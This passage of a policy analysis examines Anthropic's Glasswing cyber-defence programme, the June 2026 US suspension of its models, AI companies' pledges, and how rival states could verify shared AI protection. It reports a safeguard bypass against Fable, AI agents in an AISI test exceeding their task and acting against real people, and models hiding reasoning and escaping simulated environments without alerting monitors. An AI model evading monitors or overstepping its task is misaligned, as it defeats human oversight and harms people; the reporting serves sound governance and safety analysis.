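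Outsiders can see much less of this work than of Anthropic's own scans of open-source code. Anthropic keeps a public register of some of the flaws it has found in open-source projects, including duplicates and a few it has not yet reported to the projects' maintainers. In November the security company VulnCheck compared the register with Anthropic's totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the result. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, then checked VulnCheck's reading against Anthropic's dashboard.

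| Open-source flaws by 2 November 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Found by Anthropic's models, including unconfirmed ones | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public register | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the register | 217 |

VulnCheck used the lowest figure. The higher one counts every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, even if the maintainer never answered Anthropic's report. It is probably the better measure of how much safer the software has become. Still, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

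The gap between findings and fixes was also growing. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This is partly because people have to check each report before anyone can act on it. Maintainers had complained of this by May, when some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design fixes.

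The quality of the reports was also a problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. He examined 34 and found that 19 did not describe security flaws, while six described real but minor ones. Claude also exaggerates how serious flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those grades to only 51.3%.

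VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has some interest in making a competitor's free reports look bad. Its figures are correct but a poor guide to what Glasswing did for competitors. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, while Google and Microsoft employ engineers who can repair the companies' own code without waiting for outside maintainers. In May, Anthropic said that customers of a separate security product had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own software.

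In October, Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic and its partners had rated more than 33,000 of these as serious, counting some from Anthropic's own scans. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the survey behind these figures covered only some of the partners, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had repaired. Google and Microsoft are therefore probably safer than they would have been without Mythos, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

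### Three weeks in June

In early June, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations. Days later, the EU lost it again, because of an order that neither the EU nor Anthropic had expected. Events moved quickly:

- 9 June: Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted users.
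- 12 June: The US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both versions for everyone in order to comply.
- 26 June: The government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the order.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide, and Anthropic was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including to partners abroad.

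Most of these dates come from Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The number of organisations readmitted on 26 June comes from an unnamed source quoted in a Reuters report, which the South China Morning Post published as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

The government and the company give different accounts of what led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. David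 Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

Amazon appears to have started the dispute. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned officials after Amazon researchers got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same method, but did not report what evidence the government had.

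If these reports are right, a launch partner in Glasswing helped cause the suspension, though it may not have wanted anything so drastic. A leader that shares its system widely gives more people a chance to find the system's weaknesses and report them to a government. This is good for safety, but it means one recipient can put the others' protection at risk.

The shutdown order named only the two new versions. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so a partner still using the original Mythos Preview presumably kept it. Repairs that partners had already made also stayed in place. But foreign governments now knew that Washington could cut them off within hours. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would secure access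 against further American restrictions, according to its digital ministry, MDDI (2026).

The risk seems to apply to leading American developers in general, although only Anthropic had to withdraw a model that the public was already using. On 26 June, OpenAI also delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It limited them to a small group of partners, whose details it gave to the authorities. This gives some support to Sacks's denial that the episode was connected to the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year.

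### Terms of access by November

Lifting the order did not immediately give foreign defenders the same access as American ones. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some verified American organisations until October, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals and opened the combined programme to many more applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the vetting on the grounds that such tools are dual use.

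The same terms apply to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. They are set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | Main use | Approved users | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, confirming and ranking flaws | No default limit | About two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Up to 75 | About two weeks, currently longer |
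| Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids and payment networks | Up to 25 | No target |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top level. Todd reports that Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into that level. Joint review makes another sudden ban on a particular recipient less likely, because officials will already have examined them. It also gives the government a regular say in who receives the most capable protection.

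Access has become cheaper and wider. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), about a third of what Glasswing's partners paid without credits. On 30 November, Anthropic made it available to verified public-sector defenders in the United States through an Amazon cloud service for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

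OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber models in a similar way. By June it was giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It restricted GPT-6 Cyber in the same way in November.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, which helped repair PHP, produces repairs that anyone can install, including a competitor that OpenAI would never approve for its models, or a hospital in China. Nobody has to trust OpenAI to keep a service running, and the government cannot easily recall a repair once people have installed it. Anthropic's open-source scans have the same advantages when maintainers act on them. Both companies also paid for some of this work themselves. In August, for example, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, described in its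 *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

### How Glasswing answers the five questions

The protection works best for a rival that can act on it quickly. Axios reported that in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a publicly disclosed Windows flaw. In May, maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that the model had found. A competitor might be little safer for receiving a long list of findings if it lacks a large security team to keep up with them.

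Anthropic gave its chosen partners access to its model immediately, which is better than Reagan's offer to share a shield that did not exist. It also did not wait until it was far stronger than those partners. But it has not publicly promised to keep giving competitors its best model, and the delay before foreign applicants received Mythos 5.1 shows how a rival could fall a version behind without anyone breaking a promise.

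Anthropic, as well as the government, can end a customer's access. The company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That is reasonable for a tool this dangerous, but it means Anthropic may be judging a competitor. Glasswing's partners can protect themselves by repairing what they can while they have the model. Mozilla, for example, would keep its 271 repairs if it lost access.

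The model can help attackers. Anthropic tested its safeguards on 50 tasks from multi-stage cyberattacks, using Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model in the same programme. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for those with Defense Access. They blocked none for Red Team users, and Opus 5.5 completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic therefore relies mostly on vetting for Red Team users. Participants must usually let Anthropic retain data about their use of the models so that it can look for abuse. A competitor may reasonably worry about what else this data would reveal. Some customers have exemptions, however, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

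Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, use the Mythos model in operations against adversaries. If these reports are true, the same model was protecting some countries' software while helping to break into other countries' software. An ally might accept this, but China would find any future offer of protection much harder to believe.

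The events of June showed that a government can block protection its companies want to supply. American law could eventually create the opposite pressure, since an antitrust authority that accepted Singh's argument would want Anthropic to admit more competitors, while officials worried about China might want fewer. Anthropic would then have to satisfy both before it could keep a promise to a rival. A foreign bank or government that depended on Mythos would need assurances from both Washington and Anthropic.

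## What AI companies and governments have promised competitors

Anthropic protected Glasswing's partners but did not promise to keep doing so. In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to help a competitor. There is no public sign that the company has ever acted on that promise.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promises in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggests "a better-than-even chance of success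 in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This is a promise from a company that has fallen behind to the company that is ahead. It could help the leader slow down and take more care, but the company that drops out gets nothing in return. In Stafford and Trager's deal, by contrast, the rival receives the leader's older discoveries in exchange for stopping its research.

OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the other project deserved its help. It has decided to stop supplying Cursor, so it would be very unlikely to assist xAI, which has the same owner as Cursor.

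The Charter also commits OpenAI to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". This commitment would apply if OpenAI were the leader. A rival could quote it if OpenAI tried to dominate that rival, but it doesn't entitle the rival to a repair, a model or a warning.

### Sharing findings and warnings

Companies have been more willing to promise to share information with each other. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with other companies and governments about safety problems, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

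Much of this sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded that year. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information. Felstead notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that the public knows very little about how it works. A member that kept an important finding to itself would therefore be hard to catch.

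In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to detect customers who copy their models through distillation, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank, describes this as an announced plan that would include public reports on Chinese attempts to copy the models, so it is unclear how much information the companies had shared by then.

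The three companies have an obvious reason to cooperate, because a customer that one of them blocks can try another. The arrangement protects American developers from Chinese ones, so it shows that fierce competitors will work together against a common opponent, but it is little evidence of whether a leader would protect that opponent.

### A share of the benefits in return for restraint

Two essays from 2024 proposed more generous offers between states. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win the race. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner hoped this would prevent a last desperate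 attempt at sabotage.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

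Neither author could commit a government to anything. The benefits they had in mind, such as new medicines and economic growth, would do little to protect a country from the leader. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference comes closer to that protection, but it is the promise of restraint that Patell and Guest found so hard to make credible.

The timing makes it harder still, because Aschenbrenner's offer would come only once the rival had lost the power to punish a broken promise. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the offer arrived. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country certain to lose would prefer a weak guarantee to none, but that is true only once it has given up hope of stopping the leader.

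China may reject Amodei's terms, because its ruling party could hardly support the promotion of democracy without risking its own power. A Chinese official could also cite US limits on chip exports as a reason to doubt the offer, much as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defenses because the US would not even share equipment for milk factories.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

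The 2023 commitments are the best available test of how companies treat promises that nobody can enforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed them by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what it promised. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

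The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. This matters to a rival because a thief who stole the leader's weights could use them against anyone. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

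A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores could also be too generous, since they rely on what companies wrote about themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to know whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

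Vague wording caused some of these problems. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. When eight more companies joined two months later, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best. A promise to protect a rival would need to be much more precise about details such as which systems it covers and how quickly the leader must report a flaw.

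### Pledges that companies changed

A company can also change a promise before having to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a looser one. According to TIME magazine, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors went ahead.

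In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

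Both companies were open about these changes. Their reasons are understandable, since a careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others use the technology. But a rival that relied on such a pledge would also be relying on how every other competitor behaves.

A leader far ahead of everyone would find this excuse harder to use, and Anthropic's newer pledge applies specifically when the company is in the lead. But such a leader would also have less to fear from damage to its reputation.

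Companies sometimes slow development without a binding pledge. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which could become a reason to speed up again.

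### What could legally bind a company

A rival probably could not sue over any of these public pledges, because it gave nothing in return for them. A contract would give it a much better case. A developer could agree, for example, to report flaws in a rival's software for ten years and pay damages if it stopped. But software suppliers often limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid. That would be far less than the cost of a serious attack, so the rival would need to negotiate a higher limit.

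Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A company could add the protection of competitors to that purpose in its corporate charter, the legal document that sets up the company. (OpenAI's Charter, despite its name, is not one.) But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need a stake of about 2%. Google might qualify as a large investor in Anthropic, but a competitor without shares would not. Shareholders could also vote to change the charter later.

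A licence can be a stronger commitment, because some open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are perpetual and irrevocable. A developer that released a defensive model under one could stop updating it, but could not normally withdraw permission from those who already had copies. However, attackers could also have copies of the model.

A law could require companies to keep promises they could otherwise drop. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law does not require them to protect competitors. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws.

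| Legal tool | How competition law can limit it | How a government order can limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement between competitors | The order usually excuses the supplier from delivering |
| Corporate charter | A stated purpose does not make an illegal agreement legal | The company must obey whatever its charter says |
| Licence | There is little risk if everyone gets the same terms, but more if a group shuts others out | The government can forbid a release or an update, but can hardly recall every copy |
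| Statute | The legislature can grant an exemption | The legislature can restrict such orders at home, but not those of a foreign government |

OpenAI's promise to stop competing may be the most exposed to competition law. A company can leave a market on its own, but if it agrees with the leader to leave, the authorities might see an illegal deal to restrict output or divide up the market. Felstead lists both among the risks of cooperation between developers. OpenAI planned to settle the details in agreements, so it would need legal advice before keeping its promise.

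Sharing a warning about a software flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing to stop selling a product. Still, Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of legal trouble can discourage companies from cooperating. In 2024 Anthropic asked the American government which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. The same year, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that companies sometimes need to work together.

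Felstead suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. One possible model is a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The exemption expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025.

An exemption from competition law would not have prevented the June 2026 directive that cut off Anthropic's newest models. A firm therefore cannot guarantee by contract alone that it will deliver the protection it promises a foreign state. The most it can offer may be compensation if it cannot.

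### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical terms for cooperation on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting in or by November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

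Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that said nothing about a dangerous accident could argue that it had broken no promise.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that he would not allow strong AI regulation.

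Bessent then announced an agreement on military AI and described it in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later says only that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, which would let an AI system conduct a minor operation alone. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's more general statement that AI should always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

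Human control could prevent some accidents, but a human can still order an attack, so the agreement is not a promise of restraint. The published terms also do not commit either country to share a defensive model, a software fix or any other protective capability.

The closest thing to such a promise is the incident channel between the US and China. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from the two countries discussed early warnings of potential threats before the September summit. If an American AI agent escaped a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick call might let the hospital disconnect its systems in time. Such a warning would take little effort and reveal few secrets. The launch-data centre in Moscow, which never opened, would have had the same advantages.

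The dialogue might eventually deal with stronger forms of protection. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the issues the two sides need to address. It also describes a practical problem at their 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. To use warnings about software flaws, both sides would need people who could understand them and act quickly.

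For now, American policy does not favour sharing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

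## What a rival could check

A government that did decide to share its protection would still have to convince a suspicious rival that the offer was genuine. "We will protect you too" is too vague to check, but the rival can break it into five narrower claims:

1. The protection works.
2. The rival gets the same version that the leader uses.
3. Nothing hidden in the system serves the leader.
4. The leader has no stronger system that it has not declared.
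5. The people who have the tool use it only for defence.

Three surveys describe most of the ways to check such claims: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). All three are mainly about agreements between states, and they assume a well-funded government may be trying to cheat. Firms could use many of the same methods to check each other, and they would face a weaker opponent than a government.

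| Method | What it can show | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing by the recipient | Whether the system does what the leader says | In use |
| Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips | Which model ran, without revealing the model | On sale and tried in a pilot, but probably not safe against a major power |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Possible now, if the leader lets inspectors in |
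| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Almost anything, but unreliably | Possible now |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | What declared chips are doing | Mostly proposed |
| New chips with built-in verification | Where chips are and what they are doing | Proposed, and years from wide use |
| A neutral data centre that both sides guard | Whether secret data passes an agreed test | Proposed |

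### Testing the protection

A rival that receives a flaw-finding model can test it without trusting the leader. The rival can run the model on software with flaws it already knows but has never published, then count how many of them the model finds and how many false reports it makes. After repairing the flaws, the rival can ask its own experts to try to break in again. The partners in Project Glasswing did part of this when they checked Mythos's reports against their own code.

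Testing is less reliable if the leader keeps the model and sells access to it. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest supplier might recognise a test, for example from its wording or the internet address it came from, and take more care with it than with ordinary work. The rival can make its tests harder to recognise by mixing them with real requests.

The leader might also hold back some of what it finds. Harack and colleagues distinguish between checking that shared information is authentic and checking that it is complete. The rival can confirm each reported flaw in its own code, but it can't see any that the leader kept for its spies. The rival could secretly plant 50 flaws in its code and see whether the leader reports them all. If the leader withheld a tenth of its findings at random, it would have about a 0.5% chance of reporting all 50. But it would probably withhold the few most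 valuable flaws, which the planted ones might not resemble. The rival would be safer running the scanner on its own machines, so the results never reached the leader.

Testing can be dangerous too. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone far beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of the work by 1 October. A rival with less experience than AISI might struggle to test a powerful model safely.

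The rival most fears an attack by the leader's next model, but it cannot test how well the protection will work against that model. It can attack its repaired software only with the models it has.

### Proving which model is running

Suppose that a state runs a defensive model in its own data centres and lets a rival state use it over the internet. The rival wants to know that it is getting the promised model rather than a cheaper one. In principle, the leader can prove this without revealing the model:

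1. The leader's hardware computes a short code from the model's weights, called a cryptographic commitment. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but changing even one of them would produce a different code.
2. Testers whom both sides trust examine the model with that code.
3. When the rival sends a request, the chip that answers it signs a statement that the model with the same code produced the answer.
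4. The rival checks the signature.

A rival can trust the signature only if it can trust the chip that produced it. Each chip holds a secret signing key, and the leader, which owns the chips, could try to extract the key and sign false statements. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It lets a chip run only approved programs and keeps their data secret, even from the people who operate the machine. Nvidia and others already sell chips with versions of it.

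The non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated a related check in a pilot that Baker and colleagues mentioned in 2025. Each side could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and the code did not reveal any organisation's data to the others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that companies and public testers could use the method at scale today, and that it is probably good enough for commercial models. But he warns against relying on it if a country such as the United States or China is determined to break it, because the industry did not design it to resist such attackers. A bank could therefore reasonably use it to check which model an AI company is selling it, but the Chinese government would be unwise to trust it as proof of what an American government system is doing.

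The two sides would also have to agree on what "the same version" means. Models with identical weights can have different safeguards, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos do, and the leader's own staff might let the model work for much longer on each problem. The code in the first step would therefore have to cover the software and settings around the model as well as its weights. Even then, it would confirm only that the rival has the model it was promised. Baker and colleagues list sharing one's *best* model as a separate rule, because the leader must also show that the shared model outperforms all its others.

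### Looking for something hidden

Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks might contain a hidden switch, and Harack and colleagues note that no method available at the time could settle the question. A software repair is much easier to check, because the rival's engineers can read the code and build the program themselves. They can't read a model's weights this way. They can test the model in thousands of situations, but it might behave differently in one they did not try.

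Advanced chips are even harder to check, because once a factory has made one, nobody can inspect its whole structure without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues. This matters because a leader might supply chips along with its model, or the two sides might rely on special chips to verify everything else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could come to trust such chips. The states could design them together and make each other justify every choice, so that a choice with a hidden purpose would stand out. They could also each make a security processor to the same specification, and have the device lock itself whenever the two processors gave different outputs. A flaw hidden in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too.

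Inspectors would also have to check that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of about one chip in 1,000. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 bad chips, the chance would fall below 10%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a leader that needs thousands of altered chips to train a secret model, but a poor one against a thief who wants to copy a protected model, because a single altered chip might be enough.

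A model can also have aims its user would not approve of, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. This is a serious worry if the leader's model works as an agent inside the rival's network, where it can change files and run programs. The rival could look for such aims by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this as an imperfect but promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, and warned that it might not keep working.

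By December 2026, monitoring AI systems was becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some weakened faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong school competitor about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning. Previously tested models could only manage problems that would take the competitor up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

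AISI also told models to escape from simulated secure environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures come from a version given to testers with its safeguards switched off, and they exclude the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

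These models were following instructions, so the results do not show that any developer has given a model hidden loyalties. But they mean that a rival could learn less about a model's intentions from its reasoning or behavior. A rival that accepted finished repairs instead of an agent would largely avoid this problem.

### Proving that something does not exist

A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, as Harack and colleagues explain, because inspectors cannot visit a building that nobody has listed. The claim that the leader has no stronger system is therefore the hardest of the five to check.

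The surveys approach verification through chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones, and they are easier to count than data or ideas. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the leader's declared computers do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did those computers have enough time left over for something else? Does the leader have computers it has not declared? A cheat will look for the weakest check, so three strong checks do not make up for a weak fourth.

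Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none left. Servers around the world might also locate future chips by timing their replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A military might prefer this method because it reveals only a rough location. However, the leader could fake the replies if it extracted the chip's secret key.

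Inspectors would next have to find out what the chips had been doing. The leader could keep a record of every large job, with copies of the model at various stages of training. The inspectors would pick some of these stages at random, repeat the work on a small cluster of computers that both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same result. Power meters could help them estimate how much work the chips had done in total, and so how much was missing from the record. Baker and colleagues think this could work, but that several technical problems remain unsolved. For example, inspectors would need a way to recognise training data designed to make a false record look right.

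Small errors in accounting for chips matter a great deal. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips and the inspectors can account for 99% of their time over a year. The missing 1% equals 4,000 chips running for three months, which is already within the range that Baker and colleagues call large-scale. They suggest that a higher threshold might be more practical, because leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. But a higher threshold would also let a cheat hide more computing. As algorithms improve each year, the same missing chips can train a stronger model. A cheat could also divide the training among many small sites.

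A leader could also break its promise without a large secret project, by training the model it had declared a little further to attack the rival. Aarne and Petrie note that such violations might need only a few chips. Most of the proposed accounting would miss them.

People might notice what the meters miss. Baker and colleagues would protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff, and states could begin doing both fairly quickly. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. Harack and colleagues expect AI to automate more of its own development, which could leave fewer people to report anything.

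Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the leader's permission. But they are unlikely to see everything that happens in the leader's data centres, and they may not want to reveal how they found out what they know. A firm has no lawful equivalent, so it would probably need a regulator or an auditor to inspect a competitor's computers on its behalf.

### Checking for attacks

Each side will want to know that the other is not using the shared tool to attack. They could keep the tool on secure chips that record every use. Baker and colleagues think built-in security features or network monitors might do this, with every copy of the model encrypted so that only approved chips could run it. Their other methods would be much weaker, because a few people with a few chips could carry out an attack.

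Even perfect records would not show why a state scanned software for flaws. If both states use the same operating system and the rival scans its own copy, the scan is identical whether the rival plans to repair the flaws or exploit them in the leader's computers. The two states could agree to report every serious flaw to the software's maker within, say, two weeks. An inspector could then compare the scanning tool's findings with the reports, without having to judge motives. This would still leave two weeks for an attack.

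Harack and colleagues believe better technology would help only a little with misuse. They think states can already verify some transfers of AI knowledge and resources, but only if the sender accepts the risk that the recipient will misuse them. They think the same would be true after five years of serious work on verification.

### When inspection reveals too much

An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but what it reveals may also help an enemy attack that state. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as a general obstacle to such agreements, and Harack and colleagues apply it to AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces against him. The same problem caused Carlucci's worry about the shared missile shield and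 limited what Soviet observers could safely learn from watching its tests.

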